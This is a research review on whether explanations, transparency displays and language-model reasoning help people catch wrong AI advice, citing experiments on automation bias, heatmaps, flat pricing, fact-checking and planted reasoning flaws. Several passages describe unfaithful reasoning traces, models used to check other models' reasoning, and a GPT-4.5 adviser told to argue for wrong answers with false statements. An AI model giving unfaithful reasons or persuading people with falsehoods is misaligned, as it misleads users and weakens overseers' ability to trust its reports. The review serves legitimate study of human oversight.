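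*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a response to Skraaning and Jamieson, accepts that a more careful classification of failures may not by itself show how to prevent them, but suggests that it could help testers identify hazards before a system goes into service. In transparency research, such a classification could at least lead experimenters to test displays against failures caused by bad data, interactions between systems and automation reaching its limits, as well as by calculation errors.

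### The first failure

Operators' expectations matter as much as the type of error. In the adaptable-transparency experiments, the researchers told participants that the Recommender was highly reliable but not perfect, then gave each of them 30 wrong recommendations in 150 missions. After every mission, participants saw whether the advice had been right. Pharmer and colleagues' participants also knew that their aid could be wrong, and it recommended the wrong turn in 4 of 32 cases. An operator on a ship or an aircraft may work for years without seeing a particular failure, and gets no confirmation after each uneventful watch that the system was correct.

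An operator of reliable automation has to notice the first failure without any recent experience of being misled. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that complacency and automation bias appear at this first failure, but the vehicle, convoy and ship experiments report averages over several errors per person. Someone who misses the first error and catches the next four will look vigilant in those averages, even though missing the first error on a real ship might have sunk it.

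Transparency should arguably be most useful when automation unexpectedly fails. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* suggests that it might improve situation awareness at that point and help people keep learning the task.

Two findings give reason to doubt that transparency would help operators catch a rare failure. Gegoff and colleagues found that a more transparent display did not help people reject wrong advice from a 90% reliable aid, perhaps because they had stopped examining the aid closely. They would have even less reason to examine an aid that had never been wrong. The nuclear operators in the third experiment detected deviations less well, which also suggests that a display about the automation can take attention away from the plant. However, the practice effect in the vehicle task could favour professionals, who have much longer than two and a half hours to learn a display.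 These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger when an aid fails for the first time in months.

A direct test would let people work with faultless automation for a long time, introduce one unannounced failure, and compare how many noticed it with each display. Each person would provide only one useful result, so the test would need many participants. If half of the operators with an ordinary display and 70% of those with a transparent one would notice the failure, an experimenter would need about 93 people for each display, or 186 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest study van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had 176 participants, and licensed operators are much harder to recruit than students.

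## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice from predictive AI models?

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, but thousands of people will do simple tasks online for a few dollars, such as judging a beer review or pricing a flat. Researchers have used these people to test explanations from predictive AI models, which learn from past cases either to classify a new one (this review is positive, this patient has pneumonia) or to estimate a number such as a price. The person sees the case and the model's output, then makes the final decision.

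In most of these experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. In one series, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes.

### Kinds of explanation

Most of the explanations in these experiments concern a single output, not the model as a whole. There are four common kinds:

- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as words in a review or areas of an X-ray. On an image, the highlights form a heatmap. LIME, a popular method, finds them by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one in question.
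- Feature weights show how much each fact adds to or subtracts from the result. If a model is simple enough, its designers can show people the whole formula.
- Examples are past cases that influenced the output, or altered versions of the present case that would have changed it. The altered versions are called counterfactuals.
- Short text gives reasons in ordinary language.

An explanation could expose wrong advice if the reason it gives makes no sense. If a model labels a review positive and the explanation highlights the word "undrinkable", the reader has reason to doubt the label.

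### Why the early results looked good

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Four of the studies they reviewed had these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
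|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing houses (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In all four cases, people were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no useful information.

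Some studies include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. The researchers acknowledged that agreeing with wrong advice has different consequences and left that for later work. Agreeing with the advice is always right in such a study, so it cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors.

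### Reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants either labelled 50 reviews of beers or books as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions modelled on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. Participants who labelled reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so always agreeing with the AI would not earn it.

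Each group that had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. One group saw nothing else, so explanations could show a benefit only if they added something to the confidence score. The other groups also saw an explanation of the recommended answer or of the two most likely answers. The explanations were highlighted phrases for reviews and arguments of one or two sentences for logic questions. A version the researchers called adaptive explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. One of the researchers also chose some highlights by hand, in case the software's were poor.

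Even without explanations, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score did better than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the recommended answer was explained, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. Hand-chosen highlights did not help significantly either.

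On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

The logic questions were a particularly hard test. The book they came from explained only the correct answers, so a researcher wrote an equally concise supporting argument for every wrong option. Participants who received wrong advice therefore read a reasonable-looking argument for it, with little in the text to suggest it was wrong. They might have caught more errors if an AI had written clumsier arguments for the wrong answers. But the beer reviews showed the same pattern with highlights chosen by software, so the researcher's arguments can't fully explain the result.

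Book reviews were an exception. On that task, explaining the AI's recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could correctly label the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes and came to rely on the AI less. Participants on this task were also the most likely to say they had ignored the AI's help. The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers made it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways.

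The adaptive explanations show how hard it is to use a warning to catch errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. But it was right on the other 18 of those 25, so a participant who reversed every low-confidence recommendation would have corrected 7 errors and introduced 18. When participants saw phrases that supported both answers, they agreed with the AI less often on these reviews. They still had to work out which answer was right, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The "somewhat confident" label in the vehicle experiments failed in much the same way.

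Participants still liked the better explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-chosen adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

### A visible model and an overpriced flat

Highlights show only a trace of what a model did, but in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed some people an entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York flats using a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds the results. One version used only bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and floor area, at $1,000 per square foot, while the other used eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted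 price. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for ordinary flats, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two weights guessed the prediction best, so they understood the model better. But on the ten ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than people who saw no weights and were told (correctly) that the model used eight features. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

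The researchers invented the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. All the groups that had a model's help overpriced the flat compared with people who had no model. Those who could see the model's weights corrected its price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, had the same result. In both experiments, the effect was not clear for a less unusual flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

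This problem differs from the one Bansal and colleagues found, where participants became readier to agree in general. People who saw the flat-price model's weights followed it no more closely when it was roughly right, but more closely when it was badly wrong, which looks like poorer discrimination between good and bad advice. The data don't allow a d′ calculation, because participants named a price instead of accepting or rejecting one, and each person saw only one or two badly priced flats.

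Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the misleading flats after seeing that the formula put far too high a value on extra bathrooms. Participants had the same bathroom weight on their screens. Apparently, someone studying a model to find its faults can use information that someone pricing one flat after another overlooks.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all the flats before they heard anything about a model, then revised their estimates. This time, those who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected two causes for the earlier failure. Numbers about the model may have distracted people from the flat itself, and guessing the model's prediction first may have fixed a high price in their minds.

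A fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed half of the participants a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who did not see them, as before. The message led both groups to correct the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

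That fits the idea that the weights distracted people from the flat. But the message appeared only on flats that the model overpriced, so it also showed people which predictions to distrust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could flag unusual cases in a real system. That model would also flag some cases that the first one had handled well, and the experiment didn't test how people respond to false warnings.

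### Clinicians and biased models

People paid a small fee to price flats may not know enough to recognise a bad explanation from a model. Clinicians looking at an X-ray ought to, and regulators have counted on this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

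*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most affected the prediction.

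One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had meant these explanations to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice.

Without help, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each model.

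| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model's predictions, three for each patient, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the loss.

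The Hospitalist also reports that the damage came mainly from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear. Clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have, even though they had each patient's history, tests and X-ray. This resembles the strong form of automation bias, although the study doesn't show whether clinicians weighed the other evidence and dismissed it or barely looked at it.

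The clinicians took part through a web survey, with no real patients and no colleagues to ask, and they were younger than average. They may also have had trouble reading the heatmaps. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Bright vertebrae are a warning to someone who knows that the model should be using the lungs, but the clinician still has to infer from the heatmap that the model has mistaken age for pneumonia.

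Heatmaps have not added much in other imaging studies either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighting, but the gain from highlighting was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 non-experts to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of highlighting. The group with counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those scores do not show whether anyone would have rejected a wrong diagnosis.

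### Two verdicts on a used car

Many newer models combine several kinds of input, such as photographs, text and tables of numbers. Someone who sees only the final output can't tell whether the photographs and the numbers supported the same answer. A conflict between them might be a reason to look more closely.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers asked it about each car three times: with the price and photographs, with the price and specifications such as mileage, and with everything together. The third answer was the advice. Three car experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the advice.

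The researchers assigned 60 participants to each of four groups. The first group saw only the advice. The second also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The third saw the advice with an explanation of one or two sentences, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

The advice was right for 12 of each participant's 16 cars. The researchers balanced the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when the two verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

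Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, which equals the share of correct decisions when a task has two possible answers. It rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the fourth. The table breaks down these results, with d′ and c calculated from each group's average rates.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
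| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| All verdicts, with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The group with the most information made the most correct decisions and caught the fewest errors.

### How the slope separates agreement from discrimination

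Mishra and colleagues plotted each group as a point on a graph to show what kind of change this was. The horizontal axis is the share of correct advice that the group accepted, and the vertical axis is the share of wrong advice that it rejected. A display that improved both would move the point up and to the right.

The group with only the advice sits at 67.8% across and 43.8% up. The group with everything sits at 77.4% across and 35.4% up, so the point moved 9.6 to the right and 8.4 down. Dividing the vertical change by the horizontal one gives the slope:

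(35.4 − 43.8) / (77.4 − 67.8) = −8.4 / 9.6 ≈ −0.88

To interpret this number, the researchers compared it with the slopes that two other kinds of change would produce.

If participants had just agreed more often, whether or not the advice was right, then accepting 9.6 points more of the right advice would go with rejecting 9.6 points less of the wrong advice. The slope would be −1.

Now suppose that accuracy had stayed the same. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, a group's accuracy is:

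accuracy = 0.75 × (right advice accepted) + 0.25 × (wrong advice rejected)

Accuracy rises by 0.75 points for each point gained on the first rate and falls by 0.25 points for each point lost on the second. Three points lost on the second would cancel one gained on the first, so the slope would be −3.

The actual slope of −0.88 is close to −1 and far from −3. The fourth group behaved almost exactly as if it had agreed with the AI more often whether the advice was right or wrong, and its accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. In 100 decisions, it accepted about seven more pieces of right advice and missed about two more errors. The change is a net benefit unless a missed error does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection.

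Signal detection theory leads to nearly the same conclusion, although it does not treat a slope of −1 as exactly neutral. If d′ had stayed at 0.31 while acceptance of right advice rose to 77.4%, participants in the fourth group would have rejected about 33% of the wrong advice. They rejected 35.4%, so their d′ is slightly higher. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

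Every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and more than two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, both significant changes. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by about as much, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but rejection of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. This slightly favours explanations, but their effect on acceptance of right advice did not differ reliably from their effect on acceptance of wrong advice. The overall gain from explanations, 2.9 percentage points, was also smaller than the 3.7 points the experiment was large enough to detect reliably.

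Seeing the verdicts affected people's decisions almost only for cars on which the verdicts agreed. For those cars, people who saw the verdicts accepted 80.0% of the right advice and rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, while people who did not see them accepted 70.8% and rejected 37.5%. Participants seem to have treated two matching verdicts as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

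It would be unfair to blame participants for ignoring the conflicts, because the researchers had made sure that conflict did not predict errors. Participants also never learned whether a decision had been right, so they could not have found out whether agreement or conflict was a useful signal. The experiment shows that agreement can reassure people without good reason. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether people would heed a conflict that did predict errors.

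### What the combined evidence adds

According to a summary by Mishra and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no further effect. This agrees with the flat overall results on beer and book reviews. As with the beer reviews, the average may combine gains when the AI's advice was right with losses when it was wrong.

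Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This result covers AI assistance in general, not explanations specifically. But people who could reliably tell right advice from wrong would do better than either the person or the AI alone, so the result suggests that in most of these experiments they could not.

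Raees and Papangelis sorted the studies in their review by whether an intervention improved appropriate reliance. Seven found an improvement, five found a decline and six found no explicit effect. The interventions included many kinds besides explanations, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

Some experiments have found that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In one from 2023, also by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw which features mattered most to the AI accepted more right advice without rejecting less wrong advice. Their d′ must have risen, but as in most of the Australian vehicle experiments, they did not catch more errors.

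The interventions that Mishra and colleagues list as having improved people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice showed how reliable the advice was, not the reasons for it. Some showed how likely a particular answer was to be correct or how uncertain the AI was about that case. In 2025 work on when people hand a task over to an AI, Spitzer and colleagues provided information about the system's patterns of accuracy. Like the operator who knows that her software does badly on wet roads, someone who knows that a model overprices flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms can tell which of its estimates to distrust without studying its weights.

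## Do written reasons from language models make their errors easier to spot?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons in ordinary prose for almost any answer. Readers can follow these reasons without the special training a heatmap may require, and they might notice false statements or missing steps. In most of the experiments below, though, people who read a model's reasons accepted more right answers without catching more wrong ones, and in some they caught fewer.

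### Reasons that argue for an answer

A written reason from a language model is usually an argument that its answer is right, and the model can produce one even when the answer is wrong. A status display, by contrast, reports what a machine is doing, and highlighting marks the words that affected the machine's output.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim, and treated proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there. A careful reader can reject both points, but ChatGPT stated them as confidently as the correct explanation.

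Written reasons may also be what researchers call unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like a record of the model's working. Chen, Benton and colleagues titled a 2025 paper on this problem *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite research showing that a trace can lead to a correct answer without making sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the trace itself.

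Suppose a model picks answer B because the wording of a question hints at it, then writes a chemistry argument for B. The argument did not produce the answer, but a reader who checks it may still catch the error if the chemistry is wrong. A checkable explanation can therefore be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. But the reader is unlikely to detect the unfaithfulness. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as faithful ones.

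### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues ran one of the early experiments on whether explanations from language models help people. They asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ten related passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons, based on the same passages.

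| What participants saw | Correct on all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations and passages raised accuracy by about the same amount, but explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Some said the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, and others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

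ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a person who always accepted them would have been more accurate than any of the three groups. The people who read its explanations accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.7. The people given passages never saw a verdict, but their answers matched ChatGPT's on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, a d′ of about 0.9. With 16 people in each group, the difference in d′ is too small to rely on, but the explanations clearly made people more inclined to side with ChatGPT.

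Si and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT that is long out of date, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. People's responses to the remaining mistakes seem to have changed less. In a larger experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or contradicted itself.

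### Showing people the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace contains much more detail than a short explanation, so it might reveal a mistake that the explanation would hide. Palod and colleagues tested this with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They chose high school graduates as participants because they wanted people who had studied the subjects and could follow an explanation, but would struggle to solve the problems without one.

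Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full trace is public. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which differed in what they saw besides the answer. Two groups read arguments that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards, so those arguments could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers.

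The figures in the table are rough. The rates for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, and d′ and c were calculated from the resulting averages.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
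| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

People who read the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasons, but about as many wrong ones. Their d′ rose because they recognised right answers more often, as in most of the Australian vehicle experiments. Only the group shown arguments on both sides caught noticeably more errors.

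Palod and colleagues interpret their results more harshly. They conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data don't support this, since people who saw traces and people who saw two-sided arguments made the same share of correct judgements and had a similar d′. They also write that traces increased "false trust", meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, against 41.9% for those who saw the trace.

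Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. The largest gap in the table is 11 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that two-sided arguments help, and it cannot rule out that traces help or hurt a little.

Participants rated traces and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although traces are the closest thing to a record of that process. But traces and summaries seemed to help most on problems that people felt they knew something about. Two-sided arguments helped most on problems that people could not solve.

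### Planted flaws

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people who face errors from AI advisers in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted an answer or checked it. When a person accepts a wrong answer, that alone does not show whether they examined the reasoning and were convinced or never examined it.

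Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked readers directly. They took 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short description, from a collection that labels the behaviour as morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each situation they prepared a step-by-step chain of reasoning that ended in the labelled verdict and another that ended in the opposite one. They then left some chains intact and planted a single flaw in the others:

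- an omission, which removed a step that the verdict depended on;
- a contradiction, which rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one;
- a hallucination, which added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Human annotators checked a sample of the flawed chains and found the intended error in 95.8% of them. Then 800 online workers each read one chain and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

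| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed about six in ten omissions but only about a third of the contradictions and hallucinations. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice an omission they have to work out what should be there. Park and colleagues also note that people leave out obvious steps when they argue, so some readers may have filled in the missing step themselves and seen nothing wrong.

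These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since nobody asks the reader of a chatbot's answer whether the reasoning contains an error. Park and colleagues see the question as a test of quick, everyday scrutiny, but it still prompts readers to look for errors.

### Agreement with the verdict

Trust correlated more strongly with agreement (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). Readers gave an average trust rating of 3.10 to chains that contradicted themselves but reached the right verdict, and 1.97 to sound chains that reached the wrong one. This is fairly sensible, because the question was about trusting the system's judgements, and a reader who thinks a verdict is morally wrong has a good reason not to want more like it, even if the argument is orderly.

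Disliking a verdict also seems to have made readers more willing to report errors, but not better at finding them. When the verdict was wrong, they reported 69% of the planted flaws, against 46% when it was right. They also reported errors in 27% of the sound chains, against 4%. If a reported flaw counts as a hit and an error reported in a sound chain as a false alarm, d′ was about 1.1 with wrong verdicts and 1.6 with right ones. The d′ for wrong verdicts may be slightly too low, because a chain that ends in a wrong verdict may contain an error that the researchers did not plant. The 4% also represents only about four people.

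The practical worry is that nobody will examine the reasoning when the verdict looks right. Readers who missed a planted flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as readers of sound chains. Readers who reported the flaw rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99. Park and colleagues note that this does not show that agreement makes people pay less attention, since noticing the flaw may have lowered their agreement.

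Omissions were also the flaw people most often missed while still agreeing with the verdict or trusting the system. The published rates for this are inconsistent. The rate for omissions is 27.5% in the main analysis, but a later breakdown gives 42% with right verdicts and 35% with wrong ones. In both, the rate for contradictions and hallucinations is below 15%.

### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Readers reported errors in 50% of the hedged chains, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on readers' agreement or trust.

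The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. That is plausible, and the effect was largest for omissions, which were already the hardest flaw to notice. But the percentages for tone appear to include the sound chains, because they are much closer to 48%, the average rate at which readers reported errors across all four kinds of chain, than to 58%, the average for the three flawed kinds. Some of the six-point drop may therefore be a drop in false alarms. If so, the confident tone made people more willing to accept reasoning of any quality, and its effect on their ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound would be smaller than it first appears.

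### Models checking the same reasoning

If people miss flaws in written reasoning, another model could check it. Park and colleagues gave their reasoning chains to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same general question about errors. The models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. When the researchers ran the check five times on a smaller set, the checker found every contradiction each time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs.

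The checker's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. With the general question, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly reported errors in 20% of sound chains. When the researchers defined the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79% with the same rate of false alarms, so its d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but reported errors in half of the sound chains, and its d′ fell to about 1.3. It also became worse at finding the other flaws. Whoever sets up such a check therefore has to know roughly which kind of mistake to expect, but the main reason for having a supervisor is to catch unexpected mistakes.

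This weakness coincides with a common fault in the models' own reasoning. When the researchers had the six models reason in writing about similar situations, GPT-5.2, acting as judge, found omissions more often than any other error.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Readers who can't find the flaw in an argument might still learn from experience that the adviser is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants, mostly students, answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

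The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) instructed to argue for an assigned answer, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

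Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not, and its fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Half of the participants in the third experiment received a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message that stated an answer without giving reasons.

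| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback | Switched: helpful adviser | Switched: mixed adviser | Switched: unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

People learned to discount a bad adviser only when somebody told them the right answers. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment followed the unhelpful adviser on a question they were unsure about, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

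Feedback also had a drawback. In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so for people with a helpful adviser it was the first mistake after four correct answers. Of those who had received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Operators of reliable automation face much the same problem, although the automation's record of success is usually far longer.

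People trusted GPT-5 from the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when it won over 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A mixed record later lowered trust in GPT-5, but a good record hardly raised it. A human adviser's record did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice.

Participants could tell from feedback that an adviser was often wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, people with the unhelpful adviser thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to be following somebody's instructions to mislead them.

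### When true claims had an advantage

A sound argument should be easier to defend than an unsound one. The models in these experiments made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they argued for a right one. Participants therefore usually had a false statement to catch when the model argued for a wrong answer.

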